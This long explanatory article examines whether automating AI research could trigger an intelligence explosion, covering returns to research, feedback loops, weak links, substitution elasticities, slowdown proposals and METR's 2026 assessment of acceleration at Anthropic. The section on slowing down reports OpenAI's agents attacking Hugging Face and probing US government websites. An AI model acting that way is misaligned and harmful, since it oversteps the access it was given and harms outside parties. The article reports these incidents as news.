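Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take less than two years if *r* is 2 and more than twelve if *r* is 0.8. Yet the early doublings take similar amounts of time. An observer timing the second doubling would have to detect a difference of about three weeks to tell an *r* of 1.2 from an *r* of 1.

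Most technologies help to improve themselves a little without setting off an explosion of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including the Xerox employees designing the next photocopier. The effect was tiny and soon faded. AI could have a much larger effect that still fades, if the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the second, but the second improved the third by a factor of only 1.5.

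### Estimating the returns to research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio equals *r* when software improves at a steady rate, because the growing effort must then exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, *r* is 1.

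They collected rates of improvement from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field. They found that software probably improves faster than effort grows, which puts *r* above 1. They concluded that the first AI systems able to do all of AI research might produce dramatically better systems within months, even with no new chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious and put the chance of such an acceleration at roughly even.

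Counting only researchers leaves out the computers they run experiments on. If computing power explains part of past progress, people alone were less productive than the count suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes both in research effort, weighted by how much companies spend on each. It estimates that the number of researchers at leading AI companies and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. It also takes software efficiency to triple each year, so its estimate of *r* is exactly 1.

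That estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The studies they review put the yearly gain in efficiency between 2.5-fold, for the initial training of large models, and tenfold, for all software improvements. If effort triples every year, these gains imply an *r* of about 0.8 and 2.1 respectively. The evidence is therefore compatible with nearly every row of the table above, from a thousandfold improvement in under two years to one that takes more than a decade.

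### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The calculation of *r* assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet do. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask whether the partial help AI gives now is enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computers. Their paper, dated 15 September 2026, represents AI progress as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the effect rises when the cause rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to find its strength.

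Their basic model has two loops. In one, existing algorithms make further improvements easier or, more often, harder to find. In the other, which they call the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests. In past data, each doubling of the computing power used in training came with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. With *r* at 1, acceleration can sustain itself only if a 4.5-point rise also doubles research effort. They put this threshold at 15% more research effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its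 predecessor, Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, partly because research needs more than engineers' work. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration.

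But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gains probably didn't come evenly. Suppose the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of it. Productivity would then have risen by about 19% a point over the last eight, which is above the threshold. If the true gain over those eight points was only twofold, the figure would again be about 9%. The calculation is better evidence about the past year or two as a whole than about September 2026.

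Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and that AI companies now use far more computing power to run AI assistants for their own research, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But in their model, Good's explosion might not happen even if AI did all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could rise too quickly or another input could run short.

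Acceleration could also be temporary or confined to a few skills. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI researchers cut the first to 0.5 units but can't improve the second, the total falls from 100 to 50.5, and further work on the first process can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at the skills that matter for most of the economy. AI would then improve faster on some tests, but economic growth might hardly speed up.

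### Loops through the wider economy

Better AI also earns money, which companies can spend on chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues say this is plainly already happening within AI companies. The same would happen across the whole economy if AI raised national output enough to pay for more computing power.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models several things that build up together and feed each other, such as software, chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues use its result to show that loops too weak to sustain acceleration separately can do so together. At 9% a point, the core loop has a strength of about 0.6, so economic loops with a combined strength of more than 0.4 would take the total above 1.

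Nobody knows whether the economic loops are that strong. Cunningham and colleagues leave measuring their strength to future work, and they exclude these loops from their main calculation partly because they expect the loops to act more slowly. Their negative result therefore applies to software improving software, and doesn't rule out a slower acceleration that also needs new data centres and growing revenues.

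### How long does one round take?

The research equation assumes that researchers can use every improvement immediately. In the table above, the tenth doubling takes eight days when *r* is 2, but companies can't go through a new generation that quickly if training a model takes months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time" and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

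The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme case in 1985. In his scenario, computers double in speed every two years until AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. Each doubling of speed then halves the time to the next, so growth is hyperbolic and the formula gives infinite speed after four years. Ord proves that growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit before that date. This can't happen if every round takes at least a second, no matter how much each round achieves.

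Growth could still be super-exponential. Suppose each round of improvement takes three months, and the first four rounds bring one, two, four and eight doublings. After a year, the system is 32,768 times as good as at the start, although it will never become infinitely good. The difference between very fast and infinite growth would give little comfort to people living through that year, but it matters for interpreting a model such as Roodman's, which gives a date for infinite output.

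Ord thinks generation times will probably hit a floor. AI could redesign the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but redesigning its initial training takes months. Replacing the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He considers one sequence quite plausible:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter, and growth becomes super-exponential.
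3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate.
4. AI approaches some upper limit, and progress levels off.

No one could tell from a measurement taken during the second stage how long that stage would last. Ord shows that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future relationship between ability and progress, so whether *r* is above 1 today is only limited evidence about whether an explosion will happen.

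He also points out that such models describe an explosion in efficiency, because *A* measures how efficiently AI can do a researcher's work, not how intelligent it is. They could therefore underestimate progress, since AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. But even unlimited copies of an AI might fail at tasks for which nobody can write an automatic test. Even a constant tenfold speed-up could be hard to manage.

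### Factories that build factories

An explosion in AI software could happen inside existing data centres. To change the physical world at a similar pace, AI would need machines that can dig, carry and assemble. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster research to provide these machines and lead to the industrial explosion.

One argument is that more machines have never produced explosive growth because machines have always needed people. A factory owner who buys a second assembly line must also find workers for it, so the supply of workers limits output. Robots that could do nearly all skilled manual work would remove this limit. They could mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build new factories and power plants. The factories could also make chips to run more AI researchers, so industrial growth would speed up AI progress.

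The robots of 2025 were far from this. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general dexterity of the best of them to that of an extremely drunk person, although a surgical robot under human control could peel a quail's egg without breaking the membrane. They see control and cost as the main obstacles. Better AI would help directly with control. Costs tend to fall by a similar proportion each time total production doubles. Since 1976, solar panels have become roughly a quarter cheaper per watt with each doubling of installed capacity. They are now more than 200 times cheaper, and capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. Robots might follow a similar path. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to build the first generations, with AI designing the robots and managing the human workers.

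MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once robots could build nearly everything, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months, based on how long it now takes to make factories and robots. Doubling every year is 100% annual growth, more than three times the usual threshold for explosive growth. They add that doubling times of days or weeks might eventually be possible, because some organisms reproduce that quickly. Those organisms show that matter can copy itself fast, but they are weak evidence about how quickly an industrial economy could do so, because they grow from simple nutrients and need no chip factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know the peak rate.

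They do think growth could continue for a long time before resources ran out. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and solar panels covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much. If the economy doubled every year, it would use up that increase in less than seven years, unless it learned to produce more with the same energy or collected sunlight in space.

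## What could keep the acceleration small or slow?

The supply of sunlight would stop an industrial explosion only after it had transformed the world. People who doubt the fast scenario usually expect something to slow it down much earlier. Research may get harder faster than AI gets better at it, or a single slow step may hold up everything else. Companies could take decades to make use of what AI can do, and governments could decide to slow its development. These obstacles would act over different timescales, and it matters whether one prevents a fast scenario or only delays it by ten years.

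### Harder ideas

Bloom and colleagues found that research kept getting harder in industries from farming to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence that steady progress in such industries takes more and more research effort.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked for the same pattern in AI. According to the economics blogger Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they found that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

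Progress still accelerates as ideas get harder to find if *r* stays above 1, because the AI workforce then grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. How progress is measured also matters. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has taken a similar percentage increase in training compute, so the compute needed to gain a point would keep rising even if research got no harder.

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller gap that same month. They estimated a 9% gain in research productivity per point, and the loop would need 15%. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

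Even if AI research runs into diminishing returns, the wider economy may compensate. According to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, feedback loops between fields of research and through higher output can together offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Existing AI would also keep getting cheaper if progress at the frontier halted. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. These savings come partly from better software, so they would slow too if ideas became much harder to find.

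Diminishing returns would slow the growth of AI capability first, and that would slow everything else. They could prevent an explosion that relies on software alone. They do much less to weaken the argument from a growing AI workforce, which doesn't need high returns.

### One slow step

Garicano expects AI to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution, but not to produce the growth rates that many people in Silicon Valley predict. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that most economists think in terms of "O-rings and bottlenecks and weak links". An O-ring is a rubber seal. The space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed because one failed, although nearly everything else on board worked. Economists such as Charles Jones use "weak link" for any step that holds back a whole process in this way.

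Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up only half of the work. If AI does that half twice as fast, the project takes 75 days. If AI does it ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days. Even if AI does it instantly, the other half still takes 50 days, so infinite speed on half the work only doubles the speed of the whole. In general, if AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast:

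overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

For research to go ten times as fast, no more than 10% of the original work can stay at its old pace, even if AI does the rest instantly. An AI that could do 80% of a scientist's job would make the scientist at most five times as fast.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) uses a similar approach to compare fields from cancer treatment to software design. In his model, the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. An AI system could therefore transform one field and barely affect another, even if it was equally intelligent in both.

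The usual reply is that people work hardest on whatever is slowing them down. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* criticises a model of automation in which each new idea raises productivity across all tasks. In practice, companies would have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottleneck. Once half of the 100-day project takes no time, only the remaining 50 days are worth improving. If AI then learns to do half of that work instantly, the project takes 25 days, and two more rounds bring it down to about six. The speed-up is therefore limited to twofold only while the set of tasks AI can't do stays the same.

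Some work may still need people for a long time. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving humans with the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. On this view, AI could automate every task in most desk jobs without a sudden jump in progress, because people would still have to connect the tasks.

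Weak links can slow all four clocks, though the slow step is different for each clock. They would prevent a fast scenario only if an essential step stayed slow for decades. Otherwise, progress would come in bursts, speeding up when AI removed one obstacle and slowing at the next.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

In the 100-day project, doing more of one half can't make up for doing less of the other, but real inputs can often partly replace each other. An AI company that is short of chips could have its researchers think harder about which experiments to run. A software explosion depends on this kind of substitution, because the number of AI researchers would grow much faster than the supply of chips for their experiments.

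Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). It is the percentage by which buyers change the proportions of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes because they are cheap. Butter and margarine have a high one. If research labour (*L*) and computing power (*C*) start out equally important, the standard formula is:

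research output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/*σ*

The table shows how research output changes as labour grows while computing power stays fixed. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *C*.

| *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
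| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

If the elasticity is below 1, research productivity has a limit however many AI researchers a company runs, but that limit may be high. At an elasticity of 0.5, productivity can at most double, as in the 100-day project. At 0.8, it could rise to 16 times its starting level, which would be enough for a few years of very fast progress.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research. In their baseline model, it is above 1, so extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their other model, which assumes that useful experiments must be close in scale to the largest AI systems, it is below 1. The result therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

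In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have grown together, so past data may not show how much either would have achieved alone. No company has ever had a million times as many researchers with the same number of chips.

The elasticity probably also varies between kinds of AI research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) contrasts pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, with work on prompts and on the software around a finished model. AI agents can test thousands of new prompts cheaply, but testing a change to pre-training at full scale is slow and expensive, so progress there may require deep human thought. AI could therefore speed up work on prompts and software enormously while pre-training improved at close to its old pace.

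A shortage of computing power mainly slows progress in AI capability. It might limit an explosion in capability inside existing data centres, but that limit would rise as companies built new ones.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked how much this had sped up the company's research as a whole.

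Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI doesn't help with the other half and that people divide their time sensibly. He didn't know how easily coding could replace other research work, so he tried a range of elasticities. His formulas give these results:

| *σ* | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up in all the researcher's work |
|---|---|---|---|
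| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers stop coding once they have enough, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much. If code can easily replace other work, they spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output. Strict weak links, where code and other work are needed in fixed proportions, can't explain an eightfold increase. Even if coding were instant, researchers could only double their other work by spending all their time on it, and they would need only twice as much code.

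All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR experiment from early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the true figure for Anthropic is about 1.8, its real code output has risen 4.4-fold, and the overall speed-up falls to 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines and that about half the code might have very little value, which would reduce the speed-up to about 1.6. People also enjoy coding with AI and may do more of it than their research needs. After allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

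Making researchers 2.5 times as fast doesn't make AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the researchers' speed-up to the power of 0.55, and finds that AI progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast. That is roughly consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress. An eightfold increase in code therefore corresponds to less than a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and this estimate doesn't include the further step from better AI to new medicines or higher incomes.

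### Waiting for the physical world

Garicano's main example of a weak link is medicine. AI could invent any number of promising cancer drugs, but each would still have to go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval, which he doesn't expect to speed up massively.

Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test. Instant discovery would only cut the total from ten years to eight, but many trials can run at once. If AI found ten times as many good candidates every year and hospitals could test them all, patients would get ten times as many new drugs each year after an eight-year wait. Slow trials therefore delay an acceleration in medicine by about the length of a trial, as long as there are enough patients, doctors and money to run the extra trials. A shortage of any of these would permanently reduce the number of new drugs.

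Running more projects at once doesn't help when each step depends on the result of the last. A thousand researchers can't finish a thousand-day project in one day if each day's work depends on the day before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds this limit to the usual model of recursive self-improvement. In the model without this limit, enough extra researchers can produce any speed of progress, even if they get in each other's way.

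AI researchers might think faster than human ones, as well as outnumber them. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who writes that today's AI systems already work at about ten times human speed. They also don't sleep, so Patel expects an automated researcher to do roughly fifty times as much work in a week as a human. That speed would shorten a chain of reasoning that a thousand ordinary researchers couldn't shorten, but they would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow or a training run to finish.

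AI systems also need far more examples to learn from than people do. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, optimists answer that AI can make its own. It can write a million mathematics problems and keep only the solutions that pass a check. It can also practise in simulated worlds, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours. But checking a proof is much easier than checking a business strategy, and nobody can simulate the human body as accurately as a computer can simulate a game of chess. A shortage of data would therefore hold AI back most in fields where mistakes take a long time to show.

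Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity or capital may slow the growth of computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys has grown 1.5-fold and the efficiency of AI software threefold. At these rates, effective compute, which combines all three, grows a thousandfold in just under three years. If spending stopped growing, the same increase would take about four and a half years. If software stopped improving too, it would take seventeen years.

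By this calculation, flat spending would cause a delay of less than two years. The real delay would probably be longer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that improvements in AI software have historically depended on growing computing power, so software might not keep improving threefold a year without that growth.

Physical delays slow discovery and economic output the most. They slow progress in AI capabilities less because so much AI research is done on computers, although those computers still have to be built. It is therefore quite possible that, for at least a decade, AI will surpass human mathematicians while hospitals remain much as they are now.

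### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that after a new method is invented, someone must still turn it into useful products, and people and organisations must adopt them. Each stage takes its own time, and people's habits, rules and training limit how fast adoption can go. As Genewein and colleagues describe this view, AI may matter about as much as the internet or smartphones, and may spread slowly enough for societies to adapt.

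Software companies provide an early test. Narayanan recalls that in 2025 many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers. They release new versions somewhat more often, and it is unclear whether their users are much better off. Narayanan thinks we should expect the same of AI research by default.

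He also worries about what he calls the "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone consults the same few models and ends up with similar ideas. If AI researchers all favour the same approach, a million of them may discover less than a thousand who disagree with one another.

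Even a successful idea can stay inside the company that had it. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the American think tank EIG, argues that the main problem for productivity is getting innovation to spread through the economy. It cites research showing that market leaders are much more likely than other companies to have political connections and much less likely to innovate. AI that helps such companies defend their position could make them richer without adding much to growth.

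The best reply is that adoption can be slow for years and then become very fast. Smith argues that companies ignore a technology until it is useful enough to pay for itself, then adopt it quickly, as they did with electric power and computer-controlled machines. Imas describes the economy as "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential growth in what AI agents can do, partly because, he argues, a single agent, however skilled, can't do what an organisation does. In his model with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, the largest changes may come when agents learn to work together well, an ability most tests don't measure. Companies could then grow far larger than human managers can handle.

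If Imas is right, we can infer little from today's calm economic figures about what will happen after agents pass that point. But industries would probably reach it at different times, because a hospital, a law firm and a building site need different things from AI. Rapid changes in individual industries, spread out over time, can add up to a fairly smooth national trend.

Slow adoption affects economic output and daily life far more than AI capability, because an AI company can use its own model as soon as training finishes. It also affects capability indirectly, because customers who adopt AI slowly pay less for it, leaving AI companies less money for the next generation of chips. On its own, slow adoption is a reason to expect the economic effects of an intelligence explosion to come late, but only weak evidence against the explosion itself.

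### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies showed in 2026 that they can pause when something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

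Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more systematic approach in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The steps were to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

The pauses don't seem to have lasted long. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. OpenAI had also published figures on how well its models predict text after pre-training, and proposed that companies use this measure to track and pace their progress. A shared measure would make an agreement to slow down easier to check, but companies would still need to reach that agreement.

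Smith doubts that slowing AI progress would achieve much. He calculates that at half speed, an intelligence explosion due in 2032 would come in 2037, and one due in 2028 would come in 2030. Only a complete halt could prevent an explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could bring that about. He quotes Vinge, who argued in 1993 that automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a country banning it would merely ensure that someone else got it first. But a few years could be valuable to a government with no plan for an intelligence explosion, and the delay would be longer if progress slowed by more than half.

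Restraint also has drawbacks. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, accepts that humans must keep control over how AI systems develop their successors. But it warns that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead governments to block medical progress as well as ordinary uses of AI in AI research. An OpenAI employee has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it is sensible to distinguish using AI as a tool from handing it control.

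Narayanan draws the line in a similar place and suggests that governments regulate it. He considers the human bottleneck a good thing because it gives people regular chances to check what AI is doing. A rule could, for example, require three months of human review before an AI system helped to build its successor, which would allow at most four rounds of improvement a year, however fast the AI worked. Such a rule would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. It would also slow the growth of AI capability directly, which most of the other brakes don't do. It would last only as long as every company and country that could break it chose not to.

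## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show?

Whether anyone needs to slow AI development depends partly on how much it has already sped up. For a long time, outsiders could judge this only from released models and whatever else the companies chose to publish. In the second half of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google published figures on how well AI does their own research. The results seem to conflict. Anthropic's models appear to be improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but AI systems at the other two companies can reliably finish only tasks that take a person a few minutes.

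### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

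The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before.

Much of this result depends on three models that the public has never used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier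 Anthropic system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model), to 1.9.

The confidence interval covers random variation in the scores, but the estimated speed-up also depends on the method of analysis. METR's other reasonable methods gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. One choice is where to place the bend in the trend. In April 2026, when Mythos Preview was the newest model, placing the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a speed-up of 1.9, while placing it one model later gave 4.3. With so few models after the bend, a single high score can double the estimate.

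The speed-up also depends on which models are compared, and it fell to 1.4, or about 17 months of progress in a year, when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and make 1.4 the better estimate. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, which would make 1.4 too low.

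METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR says the estimate could be too high because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast by comparison. It could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes understated how quickly models' effects in the real world were growing. On many of the tests, models also answer nearly everything correctly, so further improvement can't show.

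Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

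Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. It may be, since METR's staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising and most of those on the project changed their minds. But METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The public evidence alone supports a real acceleration at Anthropic much better than it supports an acceleration by a factor of two.

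### More chips or better research?

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power each year, which raises their scores. It also did this before October 2025, so the earlier rate already includes the effect of steady growth in computing power. Computing power could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster.

Training compute would have had to grow much faster to cause the acceleration by itself. If training compute and software efficiency each triple every year, and doubling either one adds 4.5 points to a model's score, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then scores rise by about 14 points a year, half of it from each source. For training compute alone to make scores rise 1.9 times as fast, it would have to grow about 22-fold a year instead of threefold. A change that large would be hard to miss in Anthropic's records of training compute, which METR saw, and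 METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

Other causes are harder to exclude. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a research breakthrough, a hiring spree or a large new source of data could have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it lasted. A breakthrough that adds five points to every later model's score, for example, produces one jump, after which scores rise at the old rate. METR thinks that such causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI has since become the main cause.

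It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. If progress is actually only 1.3 times as fast, AI adds about a quarter to the old pace.

In a later essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that Imas and Garicano reached a different result. They found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much of it came from AI. Their result is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because AI companies also spend money on experiments, data and staff. It is harder to reconcile with the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons for that figure, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

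METR found no bottleneck in data, computing power or new ideas that was likely to stop further progress within twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more details.

### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic employees who use the company's best internal model told METR that AI makes them about 12 times as productive on average. The figure came from interviews and informal Slack polls, the Indian Express reports. The figure is double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

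A twelvefold gain for researchers could be compatible with a mere doubling in the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the calculation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from computing power and better software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
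2. Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to make software improve two to three times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers may need to be about ten times as fast just to maintain the pace.

Cotra stresses that her final figure is very uncertain, but notes that it fits the employees' reports surprisingly well. The fit depends heavily on the assumptions. For Anthropic's code, Kwa (2026) used a rule that raises the researchers' speed-up to the power of 0.55. Under that rule, researchers who are 3.5 times as fast would double progress at first, and researchers who are 12 times as fast would almost quadruple it. The rule leaves out Cotra's third step, whose size nobody has measured. Some reasonable model would have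 matched the employees' reports whether they had said four, eight or twelve.

It is also unclear what employees mean by "12 times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken strictly, that claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour that passed, including in meetings and while thinking, which the essay describes as very unlikely. An engineer who now writes code 12 times as fast, but chooses experiments no faster than before, might still answer "12".

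People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

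The trial doesn't show that AI slows down Anthropic's staff, because it used tools from early 2025 and today's are far better. The programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees made an error of the same size, the figure of 12 would fall to 8, which is still very large. But there is no reason to expect the same error from people who use AI for most of the working day and may no longer remember how long the work took without it.

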